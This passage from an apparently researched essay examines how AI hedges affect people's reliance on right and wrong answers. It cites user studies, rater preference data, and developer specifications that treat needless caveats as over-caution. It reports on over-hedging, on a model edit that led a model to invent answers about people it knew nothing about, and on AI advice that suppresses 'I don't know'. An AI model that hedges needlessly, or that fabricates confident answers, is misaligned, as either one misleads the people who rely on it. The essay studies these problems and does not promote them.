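In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no real assistant could do. In the fourth, they added a hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread over enough pieces. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by 6.9, but neither difference was significant.

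The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on these recordings, which is no better than chance, so it was no use for deciding where to hedge. An assistant would have the same problem, even after recalibration, if an edit erased the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers.

Poelitz and colleagues say the earlier medical experiment showed that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy. That is true only of the comparison within the first-person group, where participants were right on 75.7% of hedged answers and 73.6% of unhedged ones, not a significant difference. Accuracy did improve in the comparison between groups. The two experiments therefore disagree less than this summary suggests, and both show that hedges unrelated to errors discourage people from relying on some right answers.

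### An answer in place of "I don't know"

A firmer assistant may also answer questions that it would otherwise have declined. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how a wrong answer from an AI affects people who could say they didn't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

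In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while raising average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined only 2% of the time. The effect was just as strong when people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

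Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary how certain the AI sounded, so a hedge might have preserved some caution. Their results are most relevant to edits like removing the unknown-name direction described earlier, which made a model answer questions about people it had no information about. Getting a made-up answer instead of a refusal can lead readers to stop asking whether they know enough themselves.

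### The case against hedging

People can dislike hedges even when they understand them. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered participants' wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one person called its answers "very non-committal". The people who rate answers for post-training seem to share this dislike. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. The difference is small, but training on many such choices could still teach an assistant to hedge less.

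Current models also place hedges poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A reader who discarded every hedged answer would lose a ninth of the right answers and lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. Even with well-calibrated confidence, filtering out uncertain answers can remove many right ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers.

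A hedge on every answer would be worse still, because it could not help anyone choose between answers. People might learn to skip it, as they skip standard disclaimers. None of these experiments tested that directly, and the habit could take longer than a single session to form. Players in the capitals game recovered quickly from needless hedges, which suggests that people can start trusting hedges again once the wording becomes accurate. But the players got immediate feedback on every decision, which users of an assistant rarely get.

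Whether to remove hedges therefore depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. Suppose readers accept 10% of hedged answers and 90% of plain ones, as in the capitals experiment, and cannot otherwise tell which are right. The table shows what would happen to 100 hedged answers if an edit removed only the hedges.

| Wrong answers among the 100 | Right answers accepted, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
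|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 → 32 | 6 → 58 |
| 20 | 8 → 72 | 2 → 18 |

The first row uses the error rate that *Wrong with Confidence* found among hedged answers. Removing those hedges would add about 51 accepted errors and about 29 accepted right answers (calculated from the unrounded figures). In the second row, most of the hedges are needless, and removing them adds four right answers for every error. Even then, removing them could be a bad choice for medical questions, where the harm from one error may outweigh the benefit of several right answers.

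### What developers ask of their models

Developers say they want both honest uncertainty and fewer caveats. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence. It also lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of over-caution.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out its aims, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of an assistant's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). An earlier version made "Express uncertainty" a guideline, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Guidelines have the lowest authority in the Model Spec, below instructions from developers and users. An August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported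 premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, which a released model may not match. According to the same release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, in response to user feedback, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The update was therefore meant to reduce both excessive hedging and excessive certainty. An edit that makes every answer firmer could help with the first problem but would make the second worse.

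Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design advice, recommends first-person hedges based on the medical experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them in context with a system's actual users. To test an edited model this way, researchers would show its answers to one group of users and the original model's answers to the same questions to another group. Both groups could check other sources, and the researchers would count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.
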